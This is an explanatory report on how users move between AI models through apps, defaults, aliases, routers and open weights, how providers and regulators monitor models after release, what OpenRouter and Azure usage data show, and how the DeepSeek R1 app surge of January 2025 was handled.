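# Sudden user migration between AI models and what it means for oversight

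## How users move to a new AI model and what oversight after release involves

Users migrate between AI models when they choose a different one or when a provider switches them to it. The owner of a chatbot with a billion users can move it to a different model within days. Oversight after release is slower, because people have to notice that a new model misbehaves, find out why, and then fix or withdraw it. If migration is sudden, a faulty model may reach most of its users before anyone has completed those steps.

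### Models, apps and APIs

A model is the trained system, a very large file of numbers called weights that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An app is the product that people open. ChatGPT is an app, and GPT-6.2 Sol is one of the models behind it. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model. A bank's help-desk program, for instance, sends a customer's question to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, specifies which model to use, and receives an answer. The customer may never learn which model produced it. The bank usually pays by the token, a word fragment.

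Two apps may call the same model, so a person can change apps without changing models. An app can also switch models while a person keeps using it. As of late November 2026, OpenAI planned to make this kind of change in ChatGPT by retiring GPT-5.6 on 23 December and making GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported complaints from users who think the replacement is worse.

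### Seven routes

| Route | Who decides | How fast it can happen | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user installs another app | The user | Minutes for one person, days for a crowd | The user |
| A user picks another model in a menu | The user, among the models on offer | Seconds | The user, until the provider retires the old model |
| A developer changes the model name in code | The developer of the app | Minutes to edit, often weeks to test; then all the app's users can move together | The developer, until the old model shuts down |
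| A provider changes the default | The provider | Days for a whole subscription plan | The provider; sometimes paying users, for a limited period |
| An alias points to a newer version | The provider | At once, for every app that calls the alias | The provider; a developer can escape by naming a fixed version |
| A router selects a model for each request | The provider, through the router's rules | From one message to the next | The provider; sometimes a user who selects a model by hand |
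| Someone downloads open weights | Whoever downloads them | Hours | Each holder for their own copy; nobody for all copies |

Installing an app is the way of switching that gets the most news coverage, and it is the easiest to undo. Many people who try a new app keep using the old one. Using several models or AI services during the same period is called multi-homing, and because of it, one company can suddenly gain many users without another losing them.

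Model menus lead fewer people to switch than one might expect. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that users largely ignored ChatGPT's model switcher. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 list limited usage as a reason for retiring o3 and GPT-4.5, which by then only paying users could reach, through a settings page.

Developers can switch models by changing one line of code, although the rest of the program may need work too. For example, GPT-6 Astra rejects some settings that earlier models accepted, and software that lets the model use tools has to call it through a newer interface, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Data from platforms such as OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure give some measure of how fast developers switch. Providers also set deadlines for switching by retiring old models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a generally available model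 keeps running for at least six months after OpenAI announces its retirement, a specialised variant for at least three, and a preview model for perhaps two weeks. OpenAI may retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. Requests to a model fail once it is retired, so developers who have switched can return to it only before then.

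A default switch, in which a provider changes the model users get if they don't choose one, moves far more people. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for its Free and Go plans that week. In the announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1 billion people a week. That figure covers every plan, so fewer people moved, but it is hard to see how users would move on that scale in a week by their own choice. Free and Go users moved again two months later, when OpenAI began giving them GPT-6 on 8 October, a day after it began giving it to paying plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

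Whether a user can return to an older model depends on what they pay. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months. In large organisations, an administrator may control which models staff can use. Once a provider retires the old model, nobody outside the company can choose to keep it. After OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations with it continued automatically on newer models.

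An alias is a name, such as "chat-latest", that points to whichever version of a model is newest. Developers who use one are moved to a new model without changing their code, much as other users are moved when a default changes. OpenAI repointed "chat-latest" four times between late June and late November 2026, and recommends that developers call a named model in finished products. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind a "latest" name. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, but it has since dropped them for newer models. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each of the newer names stands for one fixed set of weights.

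A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic warns that the software around the weights, such as safety classifiers and the router, can change and alter answers slightly. Other changes have larger effects. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed an encoding bug that had damaged their understanding of images. It kept the same model names and told developers to rerun their tests.

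A router is software that picks a model for each request. In October 2025 OpenAI used a router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, including some in which the user had selected a different model. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached the usage limit on a larger model, but did not list GPT-5.4 mini in the menu. A person can therefore use two or three models in an afternoon without choosing to switch, although ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

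Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot withdraw them. OpenAI published two such models in August 2025. It can move ChatGPT users off a faulty model, but it cannot do the same for people running their own copies of the open models. A company that hosts an open model can shut down its own service, but other copies keep working. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

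### Who watches a model after release

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing office inside the US standards agency NIST. They drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They define post-deployment monitoring as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in working use, and sort it by what is checked: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people and the system interact, security, compliance with rules, and effects on society. Monitoring is meant to find faults that testing before release missed, since those tests happen in controlled settings and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

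Rao and colleagues leave the measurement of adoption out of their definition because they want to study the system and not the market around it. This is a sensible way to keep a report manageable, but it separates evidence that a model is behaving badly from data on how many people have recently moved to it. Somebody has to combine the two to judge how urgent a fault is.

The provider does most of the monitoring because it runs the servers. Usage monitoring means looking at what people do with the model, often through summaries that protect their privacy. When another company builds an app on the API, the provider may not know what the app is for unless that company collects the information and passes it on. Intent is also hard to determine. For example, Anthropic's analysis tool Clio cannot establish for certain what a user meant by a request.

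Abuse detection relies mostly on automated classifiers that flag text suggesting forbidden or dangerous use. The same flags can reveal a fault in the model. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It had deployed the update less than a week earlier to adjust the length of answers. Since September 2026 OpenAI has also run checks that can stop a conversation for review when GPT-6 Astra is working as an agent.

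The o4-mini case went well, but that depended on the fault showing up in something OpenAI was already counting. In January 2026, while shortening the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer, OpenAI accidentally also lowered the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought. It restored the setting on 4 February, 25 days later. Shallower answers would not obviously raise the number of content flags. Detection also needs a baseline, and a model released a few hours ago has no history, so monitoring has to use a baseline from the model it replaced.

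User reports can catch problems that classifiers miss, but they come from people who take the trouble to complain. Participants in the CAISI workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Developers can also use reports to test later models, which helps the next release more than it helps the people who encountered the errors. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and counted 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than with the previous model.

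Government institutes, academics and specialist firms do the outside testing. CAISI has agreements that give it privileged access to models before and after deployment, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). CAISI needs no such agreement to test open-weight models, and it has assessed Chinese ones including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Outside testers can publish a warning or tell the developer in confidence, but they cannot withdraw the model. Workshop participants also complained that outside evaluations are often done only once, which is a poor fit for a product that changes every few weeks.

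Rollback means returning users to an earlier version after someone finds a fault. Only the provider can roll back a chatbot, but a developer who uses the API can roll back one app by restoring the old model name, if the old model still runs. The remaining part of oversight is reporting to authorities, in which the company files a report with a regulator, which may demand action. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* says the EU's AI Act makes some monitoring after release a legal duty. Practice is less settled than the law. One workshop participant did not know where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security hole, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

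### What the usage figures measure

Claims about migration rest on figures that are easy to confuse. Downloads count installations, including those by people who open an app only once. Chart rank in an app store mostly reflects an app's recent downloads compared with those of other apps, so it shows where new interest is going. Sign-ups count accounts, and one person can have several; ChatGPT's phone apps have let people stay signed in to two at a time since October 2026. Active users are all the people, new and existing, who used a service during some period, usually a week or a month. A monthly count is normally higher than a weekly one because it includes occasional visitors. Retention is the share of a model's first-time users in a given month who are still active in later months, so it shows how many kept using the model after trying it.

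Token share is the proportion of a platform's text, counted in tokens, that one model processes. It measures the amount of text processed rather than the number of users, and it covers only the platform that publishes it.

In an invented example, an established app has 100 million weekly users and gets 300,000 downloads a day. A new rival gets 500,000 a day for four days and reaches the top of the download chart. Half of its 2 million new users are still using it the following week, which gives it 1 million weekly users, about 1% of the older app's number. If they all keep using the older app too, its number of users doesn't fall. If each of the million uses 10,000 tokens a week, they use 10 billion in total. One software company running coding agents through the API could use twice that, which would give a larger token share to a model that never appears on the chart.

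When a provider replaces the default model in its chatbot, everyone in the app moves to the new model that day. Downloads, app rank and active user counts don't measure this switch, and all three can stay level while it happens. The largest migrations may therefore be the hardest to see from outside, and the public record of them is mainly the provider's own release notes.

### What the cases can test

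The cases from 2024 to 2026 bear on three questions.

Fast migration can concentrate risk when a default switch puts many people on one version, because they are all exposed to the same faults. A rush to a competitor might instead spread users over more models.

The effect of sudden migration on monitoring depends on how long it takes after release for someone able to act to recognise a fault, and how many people have moved to the model by then. Heavy use can help because it exposes rare faults sooner. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will appear about ten times a day in a model that handles 10 million conversations a day, and about once in 100 days in a model that handles 10,000 a day. But more people encounter the fault in the busier model, and someone still has to recognise it among the other complaints.

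Sudden migration may strain incident response. Response time runs from recognising a fault until users are no longer exposed to it. It depends on whether the old version still runs, whether the provider controls every copy, and whether enough staff are free to respond. Response time, detection time and the number of users together determine exposure, which is the amount of use a faulty model gets before the fix, measured in user-days.

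## How fast developers switch models: API data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure

The best public record of how quickly people take up a new model comes from developers. Many of them call models through OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models from competing labs through one API, so switching to another lab's model is as easy as upgrading to a newer one from the same lab. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes every day, and economists have used these counts to study what happens when a new model comes out.

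A popular new model can take a large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week or two. But much of that traffic is new use or comes from users upgrading from the same company's previous model, and outside OpenRouter many users hardly switch models.

### Three releases in early 2025

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs* (large language models), collected daily token counts from OpenRouter's model pages between 11 January and 11 April 2025. After excluding models from before 2024 and merging test versions with final ones, Fradkin had 249 models. For three releases, Fradkin compared the new model's daily tokens with those of likely rivals, before and after the release. This method, called an interrupted time series, uses the trend before the release to estimate what would have happened without it.

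After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of the model jumped while use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change, so the new model seems to have drawn mostly existing Claude users. Google fully released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February, and it soon processed more text than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, none of which visibly lost use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly from late March without an obvious loss elsewhere, but it began as a free version with a cap on how much developers could send, so its early usage partly reflects that limit. All three jumps levelled off within a few weeks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro kept climbing slowly.

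To attribute these jumps to the releases, we have to assume that nothing else of similar size affected demand in the same weeks. If a large app that used Claude had joined OpenRouter in late February, its traffic would have looked like enthusiasm for the new model. We also have to assume that the release did not bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away.

The Gemini results depend heavily on that assumption about who uses the platform. If a developer who buys GPT-4o directly from OpenAI opens an OpenRouter account to try Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts show new Gemini tokens and no loss for any other model, even if the developer has switched. Growth can also hide losses. OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied, so a rival whose count stayed flat would have lost share.

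Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with data up to December in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They noticed that use of DeepSeek Chat V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flattened as Gemini 2.5 Pro grew, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly one token for every token Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained. The fall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use is the strongest evidence of switching among the three cases, because platform growth alone cannot reduce a model's token count.

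Developers did not all upgrade at once when Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May 2025. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell but stayed substantial. For a while both versions were available, so developers could compare them or roll back.

### The ten leading models of December 2025

According to Demirer and colleagues, the ten most-used models of December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens that month. The same ten had about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had come out.

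Some of that apparent speed comes from the choice of the ten models. A list of December's leaders leaves out every model that came out in the same months but gained little share, and any leader that started from zero must have risen. Following February's leaders forward would have produced a falling line instead, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5, which dominated in early and mid-2025, had negligible shares by December. Neither line shows how quickly a typical new model gains share.

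At least 30 percentage points of token share shifted between models in about three months, but this could have happened without any use leaving older models, because total use was growing quickly. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, counted 3.2 trillion weekly tokens in late August 2025 and 9.9 trillion in late February 2026, which is growth of about 75% every three months at a steady pace. If the older models had kept every token they had in September while the ten leaders took all the growth, the older models' share would have fallen from 70% to 40%, the same fall that Demirer and colleagues observed. The collapse of the early Gemini models suggests that some developers did leave, but the number can't be worked out from shares alone.

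Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, quick programming model from Elon Musk's company xAI, rose faster than any other model in the data. xAI released it in late August 2025, and it won a huge market share within a week. The company had made deals with coding apps and subsidised the price, and the model was free in the popular app Roo Code. Token counts for other leading models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, stayed on their earlier trends, so Google and Anthropic lost market share without a visible drop in use. Demirer and colleagues concluded that Grok Code Fast 1 had enlarged the market.

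A free offer inside one app can have this effect because a few apps send so much of the traffic. By Fradkin's count, Roo Code and a similar app, Cline, sent at least 546 billion tokens through OpenRouter in the week before 11 April 2025, around 30% of the total if the platform was handling 250 billion a day. A deal between a lab and an app maker can therefore bring a model heavy use before it has a track record in ordinary work. Anyone monitoring such a model has a few days before use grows.

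### Some uses move faster than others

OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests by subject, so Demirer and colleagues could see which model led in each kind of work. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time immediately after the new version's release, until Grok Code Fast 1 took over. Developers also switched quickly for legal work. For trivia and marketing, they had not yet moved to the newest version of their preferred Gemini model.

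A likely reason is that programmers gain more from a better model. In late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. A developer has little reason to test a new model if last year's already translates product descriptions well enough.

Concentration is also higher within each kind of work than on the platform as a whole. Demirer and colleagues measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares in percent and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Translation averaged close to 8,000 over 2025, equivalent to one model handling about 89% of the text and another 11%. Programming, health and marketing lay between 3,000 and 5,000. A fault in the leading translation model could therefore affect most of the translation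 on OpenRouter, even if that model handled only a small share of total tokens.

### Firms on Azure

Token counts can't show whether the same customers stay. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, keeps records for each firm, and Demirer and colleagues used those from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of Azure customers using each of the two most popular models had been fairly flat until OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, then fell steeply right after. This is better evidence of migration than the Gemini results because it counts customers, but it mostly shows moves between OpenAI models, since almost all of Azure's widely used models in those years came from OpenAI. A customer who left for Claude would appear in the data only as using Azure less.

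Most of the firms relied on one model. In mid-2023 over 75% used a single model in a given month, and by mid-2025 slightly more than half still did. Among firms using two or more in June 2025, most sent over 90% of their tokens to one model, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% to a second. Demirer and colleagues think most of the firms using several models were experimenting with the extra ones rather than dividing their work among them.

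Surveys suggest that firms use a wider range of models than Azure's records show. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, 81% of whom said their firm used three or more families of models, up from 68% in mid-2025. The survey counts any family that a firm is testing or running, even if the firm rarely uses it, so many of these firms may still rely heavily on one. Azure's records also leave out models that a firm buys elsewhere, so a bank that runs GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would appear to use only one model.

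Costa argues that firms add suppliers and seldom replace them. His best example is Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. It built its product on OpenAI's models alone, then added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025 after it found in its own tests that different models were best at different legal tasks. A company like this can stop using a faulty model fairly quickly because it has already connected and tested the alternatives. A firm that sends 95% of its work to one model and has only tried the others on a few examples would take longer.

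### Who stays with a new model

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had better data on OpenRouter than outsiders do. For *State of AI* (2025), they analysed records of requests totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. The records included the model, the time and the amount of text, but not what people wrote.

In retention data for eight models, with users grouped by the month they started using each model, most groups shrank quickly. The exceptions included the May 2025 group for Claude 4 Sonnet and the June 2025 group for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with about 40% of users still active at month five. For GPT-4o mini, only the group from its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no lasting group. DeepSeek's models lost users and then regained some. For example, activity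 in the April 2025 group for DeepSeek R1 rose again around the third month.

Aubakirova and colleagues explain this with what they call the "glass slipper" effect. Some developers have a job that no existing model can do, and they try each new release on it. They stay with the first model that succeeds because they build their software around it. Developers who start using that model later haven't found such a fit, so they gradually leave.

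It is a plausible story, but the study could not test its central claim. Without the text of the requests, nobody can tell whether the people who stayed had a job that earlier models had failed at. Simpler explanations fit much of the same data:

- **The cost of integration.** A developer who has written prompts, tests and error handling for one model has a reason to stay, whether or not that model was the first to do the job. This can't be the whole explanation, since people who arrive later pay the same costs and still leave.
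- **Different people arrive at different times.** Developers with a serious project may watch for releases and start in the first weeks, while casual users arrive after the publicity. Early groups would then last longer even if no model fitted anyone's needs especially well.
- **Time before the next release.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet came out at the end of September 2025. Someone who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May had four months to build on it, and someone who began in September had a few weeks.
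- **Free offers.** These bring in people who leave when the offer ends. When xAI gave its models away through consumer apps in November 2025, the mix of requests shifted quickly from programming towards role-play and other subjects. Comparing free and paying users would help here, but the published curves separate users only by model and starting month.

Two details also fit poorly with the glass slipper explanation. Developers could already use early versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and April 2025, so the people who started in June were not the first to try it, unless the study treats the final version as a separate model. Aubakirova and colleagues also say Gemini 2.0 Flash never gained a loyal group of users, yet elsewhere they list it among the most heavily used models on the platform. Both can be true if a few big customers stayed and sent most of the text while thousands of small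 ones left.

The apparent return of users to DeepSeek could also reflect ordinary multi-homing, in which developers keep using several models. A developer who uses DeepSeek in April and July but not in between looks, in retention figures, like someone who left and came back. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these developers tested the competition and found DeepSeek better. That may be true of some, but multi-homing would produce the same curve.

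There is good evidence that some early users stay longer, but the reason is not yet clear. Whatever the reason, the high turnover matters for monitoring. If most people who try a model stop using it within a few months, relatively few will use it long enough to notice a fault that appears only in long projects.

### Users who do not move

Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, published widely quoted figures on how rarely companies switch, based on a summer 2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not changed models and 11%, or about 17 people, had changed provider. Menlo has invested in OpenRouter and in Anthropic, which its report calls the new market leader. Costa recommends against treating any one series as the truth, and points out that a16z, which publishes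 the other widely cited survey of this market, has invested in OpenAI.

Still, Menlo's result agrees with what Fradkin found for Claude. Users moved quickly to newer models from the same company. A month after Anthropic released Claude 4, 45% of Anthropic's users in the survey were using Claude 4 Sonnet, while the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. These firms usually migrate to the next version from a company they already deal with, which has their contact details and can warn them about a fault.

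No one has such a list for people who run open-weight models themselves. Many of them use Ollama, a free program that runs models on a laptop or a rented server. Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year, ending in February 2026, for Ollama servers that anyone could reach without a password (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026). They found 152,137 addresses in total, with about 13,000 active on an average day.

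For five known security flaws, the study tracked servers running a version too old to have the fix. Between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded by the end of the study, and another 30% to 65% had disappeared. Version 0.1.33, from 2024, lacks the fix for a flaw that can let an attacker run code on the server, but it was among the three most common versions in each of the last five months.

For one flaw, the share of servers on an unsafe version fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Xu and colleagues followed individual addresses and found that the share fell because old servers went offline and new ones arrived with newer software, rather than because owners installed the fix. Token shares on OpenRouter call for the same caution, since a new model can gain share without any existing user changing anything.

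The Ollama figures are limited evidence about models because the version numbers are for the program that runs the model, and an owner may load a new model into an old copy of Ollama. The figures also make upgrades look rarer than they are, since a server that returns at a new address after an upgrade counts as one departure and one arrival. And people who leave a server open to the internet are probably less careful than most. Even so, the study gives an idea of how slowly a corrected version might spread when nobody can install it centrally.

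Scientists also keep using models for a long time. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting a model as in use only if it helped produce the result. Use of models released in 2019 peaked about four years after release, and use of models released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. With each later release year, the time to peak was 27% shorter, and the time a model stayed above half its peak use was 23% shorter.

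These shifts are slow compared with the weeks that Fradkin measured, but part of the delay comes after scientists have stopped using a model, because papers take months to write and publish. Trišović also required at least three years of observed use, which excludes everything released after 2023, and could estimate a peak for only 57 of the 62 models. If the trend has continued, scientists now switch sooner than these figures suggest. But when someone finds a fault in a model three years after its release, new papers may still list that model in their methods sections.

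### How unusual OpenRouter is

OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than other developers do. Their mix of uses is also unusual. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year, and that role-play made up more than half of the text going through open-weight models. They call the platform representative, but that is hard to reconcile with those figures or with their own acknowledgment that it leaves out much enterprise use and all locally run models. It also leaves out ChatGPT and the other chatbots that most people use.

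OpenRouter's data is also a small sample. Microsoft's AI Foundry, the Azure service that Demirer and colleagues studied, processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, while OpenRouter took most of the year to pass that number.

Other samples differ even on which company leads. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for developers to record and inspect what their AI apps do, put OpenAI's market share at more than half in September 2025. Menlo's survey put Anthropic first that summer.

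| Sample | Period | Largest providers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the Menlo Ventures survey, by share of AI workloads | Mid-2025 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% |
| Customers of Langfuse | September 2025 | OpenAI 55.3%, Google 13.1%, Anthropic 7.3% |
| OpenRouter, by tokens, in Lisk's data | August 2025 to February 2026 | Google, xAI and Anthropic |
| OpenRouter, by number of requests | One week in October 2026 | DeepSeek leads with 26.5%; OpenAI has 18.5%, Anthropic 5.5% |

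Analysts' figures differ even for OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues report that open-weight models' share of its tokens peaked at 45% in August 2025 and fell to 25% by December. Tunguz (2025), an investor who writes about the same data, puts the peak at 35%. One possible reason is that free requests make up a large part of the traffic and researchers count them in different ways.

Open-weight models have since gained much of the platform's usage. Tunguz (2026) calculated that they processed 69.1% of the tokens OpenRouter attributed to named models in the latest week of data that spring. This would have been hard to predict from Lisk's estimates, which run to February 2026. Lisk found that when a product's price rises, demand shifts about 15 times more strongly to products of the same type, open or closed, than to those of the other type. But those estimates cover responses to price, and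 strong new open models can attract users of closed models without any change in price, as well as new users who never used closed models.

The shift matters for response time because no single company can withdraw an open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 such models that were each hosted by at least ten companies in late 2025.

By late October 2026, different models led OpenRouter and its traffic was far higher. In a single week, its ten most-used models processed about 121 trillion tokens, roughly what the whole platform had handled in the first eleven months of 2025. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, an update with the date 17 October in its full name, accounted for 35.4 trillion of those tokens, or 29%. Use of the previous version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fell by 41% that week, or about 12 trillion tokens, while use of the update rose by about 28 trillion. Developers were again upgrading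 within one model family, as Fradkin saw with Claude, but the update also drew substantial additional use.

Free access also continued to draw heavy use. The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens that week, more than eight times as many as the paid version.

A model called Space Bunny Alpha ranked third over the previous thirty days, with 46.9 trillion tokens. OpenRouter lists its author only as "stealth". Labs sometimes test a model under a false name before they announce it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it offered GPT-4.1 as "Optimus Alpha". The lab can learn a lot from such a trial, but users can't look up the developer's safety tests and can complain only to OpenRouter if the model misbehaves.

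## DeepSeek R1, January 2025: a new app reaches the top of the charts

OpenRouter's customers are developers. Most other people first use a new model through an app. In January 2025, a free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, reached the top of Apple's US chart a little over two weeks after its release. Security researchers and regulators reacted within days. Most of their measures applied to the app, but DeepSeek had also published its newest model, R1, for anyone to download.

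### From release to first place

DeepSeek released its app on 10 January, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), which relies on data from Sensor Tower. The app ran DeepSeek's general model, V3. On 20 January the company added R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. RetailWire's *DeepSeek AI Surpasses ChatGPT in App Store* (2025) described R1 as roughly level with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1.

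The climb took only a few days:

- 24 January: Ariel (2025), in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*, estimated more than a million downloads, using data from the firm Appfigures.
- 26 January: the app took first place in Apple's App Store and held it worldwide into February, according to Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*.
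- 27 January: Appfigures' estimate reached 2.6 million downloads, as Economy Middle East reported. In India the app reached first place on Apple's chart, two days after Das Gupta (2025), in *Disruptive China's AI DeepSeek most downloaded app on Apple iOS in India*, has it at 102nd.
- 28 January: the app took first place in Google's US store.

Download estimates differ widely. Sensor Tower estimated 16 million in the app's first 18 days, almost twice ChatGPT's 9 million. If those days began on 10 January, they ended on the 27th, when Appfigures' estimate was 2.6 million. One day's downloads are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap, so either one estimate was badly off or the firms counted different things. The comparison with ChatGPT also favours DeepSeek, because ChatGPT had been on the web for about six months before it had a phone app.

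Neither firm was counting users, and some people who installed the app may have been unable to open an account because DeepSeek restricted new registrations on 27 January. One of the few early estimates of active use comes from the firm Wiseapp, which put DeepSeek at about 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea in the fourth week of January, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). ChatGPT still had more users there, and many of the 1.2 million may have been using both.

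### What drew people in

The app was free, while OpenAI reserved o1 for paying users at the time. It also displayed R1's reasoning as the model worked, whereas ChatGPT showed only a summary of o1's. The published weights mattered less to people using the phone app, but they let developers run R1 themselves and gave developers a reason to talk about it. DeepSeek's claim to have trained its model for $5.6 million, far below what American companies were spending, made a good news story.

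Press attention probably set off the app's final jump in the charts. R1's price, weights and visible reasoning were all in place by 20 January, yet the app was still 102nd in India five days later. News coverage increased over the next two days, while R1 and its price stayed the same.

DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's store shortly before the stock market crash that made it famous outside the technology press, so the crash does not explain the climb. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost about $589 billion in market value on Monday 27 January. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry the same day, according to DW. Both events probably helped keep the app at the top, and news of the ranking brought in more people.

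### The first responses

The table counts days from 26 January, when the app reached first place.

| Date in 2025 | Day | Action | What it could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | −2 | The US Navy bans DeepSeek | Use by Navy staff, before the app's peak |
| 27 January | 1 | DeepSeek limits new registrations | How fast new users arrived |
| 28 January | 2 | The Pentagon blocks DeepSeek on its unclassified network | Further use at work; staff had already used it for about two days |
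| 28 January | 2 | Italy's data protection authority sends questions | Nothing directly, but DeepSeek had to answer |
| 29 January | 3 | Wiz announces that it found an exposed database | Further leaks, but not copies that strangers might already have made |
| 30 January | 4 | Italy orders DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy | Use of the website and existing accounts, if DeepSeek obeyed |
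| 4 February | 9 | Australia bans DeepSeek from government systems | Use on government devices |
| 15 February | 20 | DeepSeek suspends downloads in South Korea at the regulator's request | New installations |
| 27 June | 152 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reports the app to Apple and Google | New installations in Germany, if the stores agreed |

DeepSeek itself could slow the surge most quickly, by limiting registrations. On its status page, which Paganini quotes, the company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for the limit and said existing users could log in as usual. It gave no details, so outsiders could not tell how much of the trouble came from an attack and how much from new users.

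The cloud security firm Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's systems because DeepSeek had become famous, and within minutes it found a database that anyone could open without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz then announced the find on 29 January (Crouse, 2025, *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*). The oldest logs dated from 6 January, but that doesn't establish how long the database had been open.

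In this case the surge in users probably led Wiz to find the open database sooner. Wiz would have had less reason to examine a chatbot with a few thousand users, and the database might have stayed open for months.

The Italian authority, the Garante, also moved quickly. Its notice *AI* (2025) gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what personal data it collected, how it trained its model and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never planned to enter the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores, and was not subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the website still worked and that people with accounts could still use the service. The order that followed was therefore aimed at people who could still use DeepSeek after the app's removal, and it depended on the cooperation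 of a company in China that had just denied that the law applied to it.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took longer to act. It recommended suspending the app because making it comply with Korean law would take "a significant amount of time" (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores on 15 February, but people who already had it could keep using it. An official advised them to delete it or avoid entering personal information.

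After downloads were suspended, DeepSeek kept sending Korean users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. This practice later worried the commission most. It ended on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). That was 74 days after the app reached first place and 54 days after downloads stopped. If 100,000 Koreans had used the app on each of those 54 days, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be 5.4 million user-days of exposure.

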